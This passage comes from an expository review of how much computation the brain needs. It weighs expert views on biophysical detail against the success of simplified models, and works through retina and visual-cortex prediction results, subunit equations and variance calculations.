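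5. Therefore, the success of simple models so far is weak evidence that the detail is dispensable, and the brain's work could take orders of magnitude more computation than those models suggest.

De Schutter's main complaint was that experimenters could not yet measure what a neuron computes. They would have to control or record the timing and position of all its synaptic inputs and compare them with its output. A laser can release a chemical signal at chosen points on a dendrite, but the beam has to move from point to point, so the inputs never arrive at exactly the same time. The method also reaches only excitatory synapses, and nobody knows which input patterns occur in a living brain. Integrate-and-fire models predict spikes better than biophysical models do when an experimenter injects current into the cell body, but such tests, like Izhikevich's comparison, bypass the dendrites.

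Shaul Druckmann, a neurobiologist at Stanford, told Carlsmith that many dendritic effects are stronger when several inputs arrive close together in time and place. A test that scatters its inputs at random may rarely trigger these effects, so a model without dendrites could pass it easily. Druckmann also doubts that the usual multi-compartment models capture everything a neuron does. A neuron can have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of ion channel, and he said the technology for measuring the relevant properties had improved very little in 20 years. If he is right, the detailed simulations used as the reference for measuring compressibility may leave out part of the computation.

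### Predicting speech without producing a sentence

Even a good score on natural inputs may be misleading. In Carlsmith's analogy, someone could predict a good deal about a conversation from statistics, such as which sounds are common, how the volume varies and when people take turns, but might still be unable to produce a meaningful sentence. A model could likewise predict much of a neuron's activity and miss the part that other neurons use.

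Baccus told Open Philanthropy that if a model of an animal's retina fails to register a tiger hiding in the bushes, its correlation with the real responses may barely fall, although the mistake could kill the animal. He still thinks a model would capture all the information the retina sends to the brain if it predicted each cell's responses as well as the cell's own responses on repeated trials predict each other, and also matched the correlations between cells. His own networks had not reached that standard, and his laboratory had not yet tested the correlations.

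The speech analogy also supports the other side. "Hello", "good day" and "greetings" sound different but mean much the same, so a model could get many spikes wrong and still convey the right meaning. Predicting language in fine enough detail also produces meaningful sentences, as language models trained to predict text have shown. The analogy is therefore strongest as an objection to coarse measures, such as a single spike count for each photograph. It gives no reason to think that the missing information depends on ion channels, since a larger network without any biophysics might supply it.

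### The crab's stomach

Eve Marder studies a circuit whose function is clearer than that of most brain circuits. In crabs and related animals, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce rhythms that control its muscles. She investigates how far different mechanisms can produce similar circuit outputs, whether in different animals or in one animal over its life, according to Brandeis University's page *Eve Marder*.

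Some of the results favour simple models. Marder and her collaborators have reproduced the rhythms with single-compartment, Hodgkin–Huxley-type neurons. Astrid Prinz and colleagues (2004), including Marder, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit. They found that very different synaptic strengths and cell properties could produce similar rhythms, so a modeller doesn't need to copy one animal's settings exactly.

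But Marder told Carlsmith that the circuit's biophysics also helps it move smoothly from one mode of operation to another, and that most computational models can't capture these transitions. Similarly, a person walking can speed up gradually without stopping to switch programs. Two models could produce the same steady rhythm but behave differently when the rhythm has to change, and an experimenter who tested only the steady rhythm would miss the difference. Marder also thinks that neuroscientists separate fast and slow processes partly because their experiments and models require it, and that these processes interact in the animal.

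Baccus draws a different lesson from the same circuit. Marder's laboratory has found dozens of neuromodulators there, and the crab has to make each one, release it and detect it with a matching receptor. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that a program could represent 20 of them as a list of 20 numbers. That would remove most of the chemistry but would not by itself reproduce the transitions, because the program would still have to calculate how each combination of modulators affects the neurons. Marder's example is good evidence that a model needs testing while conditions change, but weaker evidence that it needs much more computation, because a simple model with a few more slowly changing variables might pass such a test.

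### Why evolution might use every mechanism it has

De Schutter thinks that biological systems must be complex to evolve. If each protein, channel or cell had a unique function, a single mutation could eliminate that function and make the whole system fail. When functions overlap, another part takes over after a mutation, though the system performs less well. Most mutations aren't beneficial, so only systems with overlapping functions can survive enough of them to evolve. He told Open Philanthropy that neuroscientists often assign one function to a part without checking whether it has others.

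This explains why brains contain so many mechanisms, but a model may not need them all. A program doesn't suffer mutations, so if two mechanisms do the same job, it could use just one. Eric Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, rejected the idea that cells are complicated only for robustness and that the underlying units are simple, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019* (2019). The summary gives no decisive argument against the idea. Overlapping mechanisms would matter more to a model if each also did something the others don't, as De Schutter expects.

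Energy use gives a more direct reason to suspect that some of the detail is useful. In one set of recordings from living animals that Carlsmith describes, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies did. The researchers suggested that these spikes might account for most of the energy that brain tissue uses. If the spikes did nothing, they would be unlikely to have persisted through evolution. Cells can also process information very efficiently. By one estimate, the machinery that assembles proteins uses only about ten times the theoretical minimum energy per step, which is far better than any supercomputer. But a process that uses a lot of energy can be useful without being hard to imitate. Dendritic spikes, for example, might only carry distant inputs to the cell body at full strength.

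Jonas bases his caution mainly on the history of biology. He grew up hearing that biology would soon be understood, then watched many problems turn out to be orders of magnitude harder than expected. The human genome project produced less understanding than people had hoped. Discoveries about RNA, the packing of DNA and the structure of cells have since made him think that a single cell could perform far more complex computation than he imagined 20 years earlier. He told Open Philanthropy that, because of active dendrites, modeling a neuron could conceivably take 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as simply adding up its inputs.

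Past over-optimism is a reason to distrust confident claims, including claims that a simple model is enough, but it doesn't show that the true figure is high. Some of the exaggerated promises Jonas had in mind came from people simulating networks of neurons at a particular level of detail, so they are also a reason to doubt that detailed simulation will quickly bring understanding. Jonas thinks it reasonable to expect that simplified models of dendrites will eventually be adequate.

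### Prediction is informative but can't yet fix a number

Carlsmith leans towards simple models but puts limited trust in estimates based on them. His reasoning comes to this:

1. A model that reproduces part of a brain region's work shows that a certain amount of computation is enough for that part.
2. To turn this into a figure for the whole brain, one must know how accurate the model has to be, how much of the region's work it does and how the region compares with the rest of the brain.
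3. Nobody knows these things well enough.
4. Therefore, good predictions should influence an estimate of the brain's computing needs, but they can't settle it.

He uses a bridge to explain the difference between enough and necessary. If the only existing bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a bridge with far fewer might also work. Similarly, a neural network that does the whole job shows how much is enough, but not the minimum needed.

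Carlsmith distinguishes functional estimates, which start from an artificial system that performs the same task as one brain region, from mechanistic estimates, which add up the computation for synapses, spikes and neurons. He gives functional estimates less weight.

First, we don't know how much computation a full replacement would take. Baccus's retinal network needs about 20 billion FLOP to predict one ganglion cell's response for one second. But most of that computation is in early layers that many cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only 22.4 billion FLOP, or about 9 million each. The computation per cell therefore varies by a factor of about 2,000 depending on how many cells share the network. No one has shown that a network this large is necessary, or that it is accurate enough.

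Nobody knows everything the visual cortex does. Networks that label photographs predict some of its activity, but the cortex also handles movement, fills in missing parts of a scene and learns. In one experiment, mice ran along a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places, and neurons in V1 responded differently depending on where the mouse thought it was. Images also leave much of the activity unexplained in the monkey V1 recordings that Du and colleagues used. The experimenters recorded 307 neurons but kept only the 166 in which repeated images accounted for at least 15 percent of the variation in responses. Even in those neurons, the average was about 28 percent. Noise correction excludes the remaining variation when models are scored, although some of it may reflect work the cortex is doing.

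The retina's function is much clearer, but the retina may not be representative of the brain. It probably learns less than other regions, has fewer connections per cell and sends signals mostly in one direction. Carlsmith doesn't assume that these differences make the rest of the brain harder to simulate. Meister would even accept an estimate scaled up from the retina as an upper limit for the whole brain, since the retina has about a hundred cell types and intricate wiring.

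Mechanistic estimates don't require matching a brain region to a task, and Carlsmith uses them to reach a range he finds plausible for the whole brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the transistor comparison undermines these estimates, because they rely on counting parts without an understanding of how those parts produce the result. Carlsmith acknowledges this, so his preference for them reflects a judgement that the uncertainty in matching regions to tasks is worse. A reader persuaded by the transistor comparison could reasonably judge the opposite.

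De Schutter would object to offering any range, since he thinks researchers can't yet limit how much biological detail might matter. Carlsmith replies to this sort of argument that a high figure isn't the best guess just because it can't be ruled out. He also distinguishes how neuroscientists should work from how someone should bet today. A scientist may have good reason to study every ion channel while betting that most won't matter. Jonas, who would like experts to make such bets, expects the error bars on any estimate to span about ten orders of magnitude.

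### The questions that divide them

The disagreement is about what the brain's own computation requires. De Schutter accepts that engineers could probably build AI that has very little to do with how the brain works, so cheap and capable AI would not by itself prove him wrong. These questions bear on the dispute more directly:

- How accurately do small networks predict the retina's output, and do they miss anything an animal needs?
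- How much of the activity in the visual cortex can a model predict from an image, and what explains the rest?
- How small can such a model become before it loses accuracy?
- Does one cortical neuron do something that only a deep network can imitate, or would a couple of point neurons be enough?
- Does a model with fewer parameters also need fewer operations?
- Do the models still work on unfamiliar images, and would similar ones work in parts of the brain with more feedback and learning?

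## How well small networks predict the retina

Experimenters can keep a retina working in a dish, project any pattern onto its photoreceptors and record the spikes it would normally send to the brain. Few other neural circuits allow this much control over the input, so the retina is a good place to test whether a small model can replace a circuit. Meister's equations describe what such a model might contain, and fitted networks show how much of the cells' firing it can predict.

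### The subunit equations

Meister extends the subunit model over space and time and gives each type of cell its own settings. The signal in a bipolar cell of type i at position x on the retina is

Bᵢ(x, t) = ∫∫ Kᵢ(x′ − x, t′ − t) · S(x′, t′) dx′ dt′

S is the brightness at each point x′ and moment t′. The kernel K weights each nearby point and recent moment, so it is the LN model's filter with time added. For a bipolar cell that prefers light, K is positive in a small central patch and negative in a ring around it, partly because horizontal cells carry inhibition sideways. K depends only on the distance and direction from x to x′, so every bipolar cell of one type applies the same filter in its own place, as in a convolutional network.

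A ganglion cell of type j then adds up the bipolar cells' outputs:

Gⱼ(x, t) = Σᵢ Σ_x′ wⱼᵢ(x′ − x) · Nⱼᵢ(Bᵢ(x′, t))

N is the curve that relates a bipolar cell's signal to what crosses the synapse. It is usually a rectifier, which passes positive signals and sets negative ones to zero. The weight w is how strongly a bipolar cell of type i at x′ drives the ganglion cell at x. The sums run over the roughly 12 bipolar types and all their positions.

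Many applications stop here and let K absorb the effects of the amacrine cells. When that isn't enough, the modeller computes each amacrine signal Aₖ by pooling bipolar outputs in the same way, then adds a second term:

Gⱼ(x, t) = Σᵢ Σ_x′ wⱼᵢ(x′ − x) · Nⱼᵢ(Bᵢ(x′, t)) + Σₖ Σ_x″ vⱼₖ(x″ − x) · Mⱼₖ(Aₖ(x″, t))

M is the curve at the amacrine cell's synapse, and v is its weight, which is negative for inhibition. A signal that takes this route passes through three filtering stages instead of two. The result G can represent a firing rate or a current that drives a separate spiking model.

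### A texture whose average brightness never changes

A small example shows why the rectifier matters. Suppose a ganglion cell pools four bipolar cells in a row, each with a weight of ¼, and each bipolar cell covers one stripe of a striped pattern. Relative to mid-grey, the stripes have brightness +1, −1, +1, −1. The bright and dark stripes swap every half second, but their average brightness stays at zero. Each bipolar cell responds briefly when its stripe changes.

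At a swap, the four changes are −2, +2, −2 and +2. If N were a straight line, the ganglion cell would receive ¼ × (−2 + 2 − 2 + 2) = 0 and would never respond. With a rectifier, it receives ¼ × (0 + 2 + 0 + 2) = 1. At the next swap, the other two bipolar cells respond and the total is again 1. The pattern repeats every second, but the cell fires twice in that time, which is called frequency doubling.

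If the stripes were half as wide, each bipolar cell would cover one bright and one dark stripe. The changes would cancel before they reached the rectifier, and the ganglion cell would not respond. The finest texture the ganglion cell can detect therefore depends on the size of its bipolar cells' receptive fields, not the size of its own.

An LN model with one smooth filter over the whole receptive field predicts no response to any of these patterns. This is a serious gap because real scenes are full of edges and textures. Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* that ganglion cells often respond to spatial structure even when the receptive field's overall illumination hasn't changed, yet many models still start from a linear receptive field.

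### What the equations cover

Meister traces a range of ganglion cell behaviour to particular parts of the model:

| What the cell does | What produces it in the model |
|---|---|
| Responds to light in the centre of its field, less if the surround is lit too | The negative ring in K, plus inhibition from amacrine cells |
| Fires when fine texture changes | Rectification in N |
| Prefers one direction of motion | Delayed inhibition from one side |
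| Responds to a moving object but not to motion of the whole scene | The amacrine term, with a suitable curve |
| Fires near the front edge of a moving object | Nonlinear bipolar and amacrine inputs, spread suitably over the cell's dendrites |
| Fires sooner after a dimming than after a brightening | Input from two kinds of bipolar cell, with slower kernels for the kind that prefers light |

The basic model leaves out several things that modellers have to add when they matter, the largest being light adaptation. Photoreceptors change their sensitivity by many factors of ten as the light level changes, but K is fixed. Many experiments avoid this problem by varying the light over a narrow range, but natural scenes contain strong local differences in brightness. Meister suggests adding a gain control before the bipolar stage to turn the signal down when the light is strong.

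The model also gives each cell a single output. A bipolar cell has several output terminals, and an amacrine cell can inhibit one of them without affecting the rest. Meister would treat each terminal as another LN unit, as he does with the dendrites of starburst cells. The equations use the same kernels everywhere on the retina, although the receptive fields of primate ganglion cells vary greatly in size between the centre and the edge. Synapses that weaken or strengthen with use also need extra equations.

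None of these additions requires modeling ion channels or hundreds of compartments. But most of the explanations in the table come from separate experiments with simple stimuli, and the settings can be chosen for each one individually. Using one fitted model to predict a cell's response to every moment of a natural movie is harder.

### From single filters to three layers

Early predictive models used a single filter, as the LN model does. Adding feedback from the cell's own recent spikes gives a generalised linear model (GLM), which predicts responses well for small patches of white noise, a random pattern of black and white squares. Virgili and Marre cite a 2016 study of the primate retina by Alexander Heitman and colleagues as evidence that such nearly linear models don't generalise to natural scenes.

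The number of stages a model needs depends on the stimulus. Virgili and Marre report that two stages, as in Meister's shorter equation for the ganglion cell, are often enough for still photographs flashed onto the retina. For movies, models seem to need at least three. Virgili and Marre base this conclusion partly on convolutional networks that Lane McIntosh and colleagues introduced in 2016.

The same Stanford group gave the fullest account of these networks in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023), first released as a preprint in 2018. The team placed retinas from larval tiger salamanders on an array of 60 electrodes and showed them natural images on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. The image jittered at random, as it would with small eye movements, and jumped to a new view every second. The team trained the networks on about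 54 minutes of these recordings, then tested how well they predicted the average response to a separate one-minute clip shown five to ten times.

The network has three layers, each followed by a rectifying curve. The first applies eight filters, each covering 15 by 15 squares and the previous 400 milliseconds. The second applies eight purely spatial filters of 11 by 11, and the third computes a separate weighted sum of the second layer's outputs for each ganglion cell. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried different numbers of filters and chose eight for each of the first two layers, the fewest that came close to the best accuracy. They also found that adding a fourth layer did not help.

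The shared layers are small. During fitting, the team built each large filter from a chain of 3-by-3 filters, which took 6,336 parameters for the first layer and, from the sizes they give, 2,880 for the next. Each ganglion cell adds a separate readout with 5,408 parameters, so the readouts hold most of the parameters in a network for many cells. Multiplying out the chains after fitting turns the first layer's 6,336 parameters into 72,000 weights without changing the predictions, so the parameter count depends on how the function is written.

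### How close to the limit?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe their network's accuracy as nearing experimental limits. In their chart of results, the network's average correlation with the recorded responses is above 0.7, much higher than that of the LN models and GLMs. The cells' responses on different blocks of trials correlated with each other at about 0.8.

The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because 0.8 is the correlation between two noisy averages, while 0.7 is the correlation between a noisy average and a noiseless prediction. To correct for the noise, we can divide 0.7 by √0.8, which gives 0.78, and square the result to get 0.61. On this calculation, the network predicts roughly 60 percent of the explainable variance. The true share could be somewhat lower, because the network's score uses the average of all the trials, which is less noisy than the average of either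 block.

The cells are also a narrow sample. The score covers 26 ganglion cells from three retinas, and the team kept only cells whose responses correlated above 0.3 between blocks. Seventeen were fast OFF cells, five were medium OFF cells, three were slow OFF cells, and one was an ON cell, which prefers brightening to dimming. The result therefore applies mainly to one type of salamander cell and provides little evidence about most of the roughly 40 types of ganglion cell that Meister counts.

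In *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, Batty, Merel and colleagues (2017) trained recurrent networks, in which some of the activity at one moment feeds into the next. The networks predicted how parasol cells, a common type of primate ganglion cell, respond to natural images. Networks that shared features across cells outperformed GLMs and needed surprisingly little training data. The score usually quoted for them is about 80 percent of explainable variance. That is higher than the salamander figure, but the two come from different species, cell types and recordings, so they don't show that recurrence is the better design.

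### Effects the network never saw

Testing a network on stimuli unlike its training data is a better way to tell whether it has captured the retina's computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained their networks only on jittering photographs, with no moving bars or regular flashes, then showed them the artificial stimuli that physiologists had used to discover various retinal effects.

The models reproduced nearly all the effects the team tested. As in the worked example, the model cells responded at twice the frequency of a reversing pattern. They responded sooner to stronger flashes, fired near the front edge of a moving bar, and fired together when the bar reversed direction. They also showed the omitted stimulus response, in which a regular series of flashes stops and a ganglion cell fires a large burst at about the time the next flash was due.

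The exception was sensitivity to object motion. The training images had moved only as a whole, and the effect appeared when the team trained new networks on movies of swimming fish. Networks trained on white noise also failed to reproduce the omitted stimulus response and showed much weaker versions of some other effects.

This is strong evidence that the networks do more than pick up loose statistical regularities in the firing. It also shows that a network can lack an ability the retina has because its training never required it, and that a good average score on those images would not reveal this. Baccus's example of a retina model that misses a tiger would be a failure of this kind. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025), which tests a modified convolution on the same 26 cells, notes that these videos may also lack the patterns that approaching and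 receding objects create.

### Whether the network's parts match the retina's

To test whether their networks reproduce the retina's output by the same steps as the retina, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the units inside the networks with 43 interneurons, the cells between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells. They had recorded these interneurons in other retinas with fine electrodes: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could have been either. None of the networks' training data came from interneurons.

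The team showed the cells and the networks the same white noise. For each real interneuron, they searched a network's 16 types of unit for the one whose signal correlated best with the recording. These matches were about as good as the best matches between real interneurons. Picking the best of 16 candidates inflates the correlation, but the comparison between real interneurons also used the best match, from a larger pool. The matches barely changed when the team retrained the networks from different random starting points.

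Earlier work on single cells supports a similar conclusion. In *Revealing Fine Structures of the Retinal Receptive Field by Deep Learning Networks*, Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2018) first simulated a ganglion cell with four subunits, so they knew which filters a network should find. A network trained on the simulated cell's spikes recovered those four filters, and a fifth filter learned only noise. They then trained networks on white-noise recordings from real salamander cells. Some filters became compact spots about the size of a bipolar cell's receptive field, while the rest stayed close to zero. Deleting the near-zero filters barely changed the accuracy, but keeping the same number of randomly chosen filters destroyed it. At least for white noise, predicting one ganglion cell's response seems to require only a modest set of filters, which resemble bipolar cell receptive fields.

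However, a unit that responds like a real cell doesn't necessarily play the same role in the circuit. The networks' units can excite some targets and inhibit others, which most retinal cells can't do. Every signal also has to pass through the middle layer, but real bipolar cells connect directly to ganglion cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't claim that each layer corresponds to one class of cell.

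The omitted stimulus response shows how this can mislead. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) calculated how much each first-layer unit contributed to the response and reduced the network to the three most important pathways, one preferring dimming and two preferring brightening. The reduced network still produced the burst at the right time, which led them to propose that the retina combines bipolar cells with different timing. The 2023 paper describes a similar mechanism, but with two pathways preferring dimming and one preferring brightening.

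According to Virgili and Marre, experiments by Ebert and colleagues in 2024 pointed instead to a mechanism that depends on an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with repeated use. The Stanford network could not have contained such a synapse, because only its first layer handles time and that layer's filters are fixed, so it had learned to produce the right output in a different way.

A network that uses a different mechanism from the retina's can still help measure how much computation the retina's work requires, as long as its output is right. For example, a fixed filter can stand in for a weakening synapse if it has the same effect. But the two mechanisms might agree on the stimuli tested so far and disagree on others, such as a series of flashes that lasts much longer than the network's 400-millisecond memory.

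### Newer models and wider tests

Recent work has tried both to shrink the networks and to test them on more kinds of retina. Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025), in *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*, used the Stanford recordings to compare a convolutional network with networks whose internal state follows a differential equation, a little like the voltage in a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. They tested two such designs, called LTC and CfC, along with the LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. For the largest recording, of 27 cells, the results were:

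| Network | Parameters | Correlation | Average error in firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 421,993 | 0.586 | 4.72 |
| LTC | 59,830 | 0.529 | 2.94 |
| CfC | 55,144 | 0.517 | 3.03 |
| LSTM | 53,563 | 0.399 | 3.62 |

Which network is best depends on the measure. The convolutional network was best at predicting when a cell would fire, but it often predicted far too much firing. Correlation does not reflect this error because it ignores scale. The LTC network had a seventh as many parameters and a much smaller average error, but its timing was worse. On a recording of 14 cells, the correlations were closer, at 0.569 for the LTC network and 0.586 for the convolutional network, and the LTC network had about a fifth as many parameters.

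Part of the sevenfold reduction in size comes from the choice of comparison. Dobek and colleagues compared the LTC network with their own version of the 2023 network. They worked from its published description, but had to change some settings, including the measure of error that training minimises, to match its accuracy. Their version is also larger than the original, which would need only about 155,000 fitted parameters for 27 cells. The LTC network is smaller than the original by a factor of 2.6.

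The correlations in the table are well below 0.7, although Dobek and colleagues say that their adjusted network came very close to the published results. The most likely reason is that they averaged over all 50 ganglion cells in the three public recordings, while the 2023 scores cover only the 26 most reliable. Anyone comparing retina models by their headline correlations could mistake this difference for a difference in model quality.

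*The openretina Project* (D'Agostino, Zenkel and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared toolkit that allows fairer comparisons. It used the same code to score a convolutional network on each of five public datasets from mice, salamanders and marmosets, excluding cells with less than 15 percent explainable variance in their responses. For networks trained on natural movies, the noise-corrected R² ranged from 0.45 to 0.71. Networks for still images scored higher, but their task was easier because each image stayed up for 300 milliseconds and nothing moved.

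D'Agostino and colleagues conclude that even the best models leave substantial explainable variance unexplained. This is more consistent with the figure of roughly 60 percent for the salamander network than with the claim that prediction is close to its limit. The cause of the shortfall is less clear, because the datasets differ in species, recording method, colour and number of repeats all at once. The mouse recordings also include only three repeats of each test clip, too few to measure the noise well. Some of the shortfall comes from the input, since giving the network colour or a sharper picture on the mouse data raised the noise-corrected R², though it barely changed the correlation.

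A single architecture with the same settings may not suit every cell. Shahidi (2025) compared simple models of how ganglion cells suppress their own responses, using recordings from axolotls, mice and marmosets. One model subtracts a second filter's output from the first, another divides by it, and a third uses feedback from the cell's own activity. For most cells, subtraction and division did about equally well and beat both the feedback model and a plain LN model. Their relative performance depended on the cell type, species and stimulus, and division generalized best to new contrasts and flicker speeds. The models differ in a few filters and how these are combined, and all are far simpler than a simulation of membranes.

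Virgili and Marre warn that models need more parameters as stimuli become more natural, and that many different settings, including some that fit noise, can then fit the same recording equally well. They propose narrowing the choice of settings with wiring diagrams of real retinas and studying the retina one visual task at a time. *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) fitted LN models and convolutional networks to primate cells exposed to both white noise and naturalistic movies. Virgili and Marre cite it as an example of limited generalisation despite precautions against overfitting.

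### Changing light

The Stanford experiments kept the average light level constant, so their networks never had to adapt to a brighter or darker scene. Outdoors, the light falling on the retina can change enormously when an animal moves from sun to shade.

In 2024, Saad Idrees and colleagues put a model of the photoreceptor's chemistry in front of a convolutional network. The photoreceptor model adjusts the sensitivity at each point as the light changes, and the network models the rest of the retina's processing. On recordings from primates and rats, the combined model predicted ganglion cell responses better than an ordinary convolutional network when the stimulus included large changes in light level.

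A ganglion cell's sensitivity can drift for many seconds after a change in contrast, much longer than the network's 400-millisecond memory. Maheswaranathan and colleagues at Stanford say they have also begun to add biophysical components to their model, to capture the slow changes at synapses that probably cause this drift.

Both additions support part of De Schutter's case, because adding biophysical detail improved the models. But each model adds detail in only one place, where it describes a whole cell or synapse with a few slowly changing quantities. Neither model divides cells into compartments. Baccus expected photoreceptor adaptation to be fairly easy to include, and these models suggest he was right.

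### What would show that the retina is solved

No published network yet covers the retina's whole job. A convincing one would have to pass four tests at once:

- **All the cell types.** Virgili and Marre give at least 32 types of ganglion cell in the mouse and 23 to 32 in the macaque. The model should predict every type with one set of shared layers, including rare types and those that respond weakly to photographs. It would probably need more than eight filters per layer. Maheswaranathan and colleagues expect the number to rise even for their own cells if each unit has to be purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, as most real cells are.
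- **Natural light levels.** The test movies should run from dim to bright without refitting, and should last long enough for slow adaptation to matter.
- **New kinds of scene.** The model should still work when the test includes approaching objects, independent motion or other events that its training movies lacked.
- **Single trials.** The brain receives each response once, not the average of ten. A model should therefore produce a realistic spread of spike trains, with the right correlations between cells. D’Agostino and colleagues plan to score the whole range of responses a model predicts instead of only the mean.

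If a small network passed all four tests, Meister's view would be hard to reject for the retina. If networks kept failing until modellers added dendritic compartments or particular ion channels, De Schutter's view would become more plausible. To quantify the retina's compressibility, researchers would also have to run a detailed simulation of the same patch of retina on the same movies and score it the same way.

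## How well networks predict neurons in the visual cortex

A model of a cortical neuron has to approximate more circuitry than a model of a retinal ganglion cell, but the best scores are similar. Depending on the species and the recording, networks predict roughly half to three-quarters of the explainable variance. In monkey V1, however, less than a third of a typical neuron's variance is explainable, so a model with a good score predicts only about 15 percent of the total variance in the neuron's responses on individual trials.

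### Two ways to build the model

The first way is to borrow a network that already recognises objects in photographs. The modeller runs the experiment's images through it and takes the activity of one inner layer, which gives a long list of numbers Φ(x) for each image x. The predicted firing rate is then

r(x) = f(w · Φ(x) + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the list, b is a constant, and f is a curve that keeps the rate positive. The modeller fits w and b to the recordings but keeps Φ fixed. The features therefore come entirely from the recognition task, and the recordings determine only how the model combines them.

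The second way is to fit Φ to the recordings as well. One neuron rarely supplies enough data for this, so all the neurons share a core, as in the Stanford retina networks. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which each readout takes its features from a single position. Two neurons that do the same thing in different parts of the visual field can therefore have the same weights and differ only in position.

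If a task-trained model predicts a neuron well, the neuron's features resemble those that help with recognising objects. A data-trained model isn't limited to such features, so it tests more directly how simple a function can reproduce the neuron's responses, but it needs far more recordings.

### The first results

Task-trained models had their first big success in the higher visual areas. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, tested nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks on pictures of objects placed against unrelated backgrounds. They compared each network's accuracy at naming the object's category with how well its outputs predicted recordings from 168 sites in monkey IT. More accurate networks tended to predict the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.55 among networks with randomly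 chosen settings and 0.78 among those the team had tuned for recognition.

The team then built a larger, four-layer network that matched human accuracy on the task. Its top layer predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below predicted 51.7 percent in V4. Yamins and colleagues also tested whether category information alone could predict the neurons' responses as well. A hypothetical model with perfect access to every label did worse than the network in IT and predicted almost nothing in V4.

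Later work found that early layers of recognition networks predict V1 and later layers predict V4 and IT, according to *STSBench*, a 2026 dataset paper. That ordering may not be essential, though. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (2023), St-Yves, Allen and colleagues trained networks directly on brain scans covering human V1 to V4, and the networks did not arrange their features in the same sequence.

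*Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) is the standard comparison of the two approaches for individual V1 neurons. Du and colleagues later used its monkey recordings for their minimodels. The best task-trained model used the fifth of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers and predicted 51.6 percent of the explainable variance. The first layer predicted only 31 percent, and accuracy fell in layers beyond the fifth. A three-layer network trained on the recordings alone predicted 49.8 percent.

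The two models scored nearly the same, but different things limited them. The VGG-19 model did just as well with a fifth of the training images, so more recordings would probably not have helped it. Cadena and colleagues attributed its remaining errors to a mismatch between VGG-19's features and V1's. The data-trained network needed all the images to reach its score and might have scored higher with more.

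A low score can come from a badly fitted readout even when the features are good. The VGG-19 model has 25,600 readout weights for each neuron, and Cadena and colleagues added penalties that pushed most of them to zero. Without the penalties, the same features predicted only 33 percent.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

The published scores for monkey V1 cover only 166 of the 307 recorded neurons. Cadena and colleagues excluded 45 because too few images were repeated in their sessions, and another 96 because their explainable variance was below 15 percent.

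In the neurons that remained, the explainable share averaged 28.5 percent. Multiplying this by the VGG-19 model's score gives the share of total variance that the model predicts:

0.516 × 0.285 ≈ 0.147

So the model predicts about 15 percent of the total variance and misses another 14 percent that is repeatable. The other 71 percent, or just over, differs between showings of the same image. The 15 percent is approximate because it is the product of two averages. If the model does best on the neurons that respond most reliably, the true share is a little higher.

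The same conversion works for other models of these neurons:

| Model | Share of explainable variance | Approximate share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear | 16% | 5% |
| One-layer convolutional network, similar to a subunit model | 35% | 10% |
| Bank of hand-designed filters | 46% | 13% |
| Three-layer network trained on the recordings | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | 52% | 15% |
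| Networks of Du and colleagues | 56% | 16% |

The hand-designed filters are Gabor filters, striped patches that fade at the edges, which vision scientists have long used to describe V1. They come within six points of VGG-19, so deep learning has improved less on the older description of V1 than a comparison with the LN model suggests. Some of that improvement may come from divisive normalisation, a familiar operation that divides each unit's output by the pooled activity of other units. According to *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, adding this step to a subunit model closed half the gap to the best model of the same 166 neurons.

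The 28.5 percent also depends on the window in which the experimenters counted spikes, which was 60 milliseconds. The neurons fired about 21 times a second, so a typical count was between one and two spikes, and counts that small vary a lot by chance. If spikes arrive at random around a steady rate set by the image, as the fitted models assume, doubling the window would double the variance due to chance but quadruple the variance due to the image. The image's share would then rise from 28.5 to about 44 percent. Much of the "noise" in this dataset could therefore come from the brief window rather than from hidden computation in the neuron.

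### Digital twins of mouse and monkey cortex

Since 2019, progress on data-trained models has come mostly from larger recordings. Du and colleagues showed each of their mice between 32,000 and 53,000 images. Their largest network predicted 73 percent of the explainable variance in mouse V1, compared with 31 percent for an LN model. An earlier network had scored 44 percent on a different mouse dataset. Du and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to training on about 30,000 images instead of about 5,000, and to cleaner signals from a newer fluorescent protein. Recording more neurons at once made almost no difference to accuracy.

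Because no experiment can show one mouse every image a researcher might want to test, some groups have pooled recordings from many animals to build "digital twins", networks that predict a particular animal's neurons well enough for researchers to run experiments on the network first. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos. The recordings covered about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. For each new mouse, the team froze the core and fitted only the readout and two smaller parts that account for the animal's eye position, running and pupil size.

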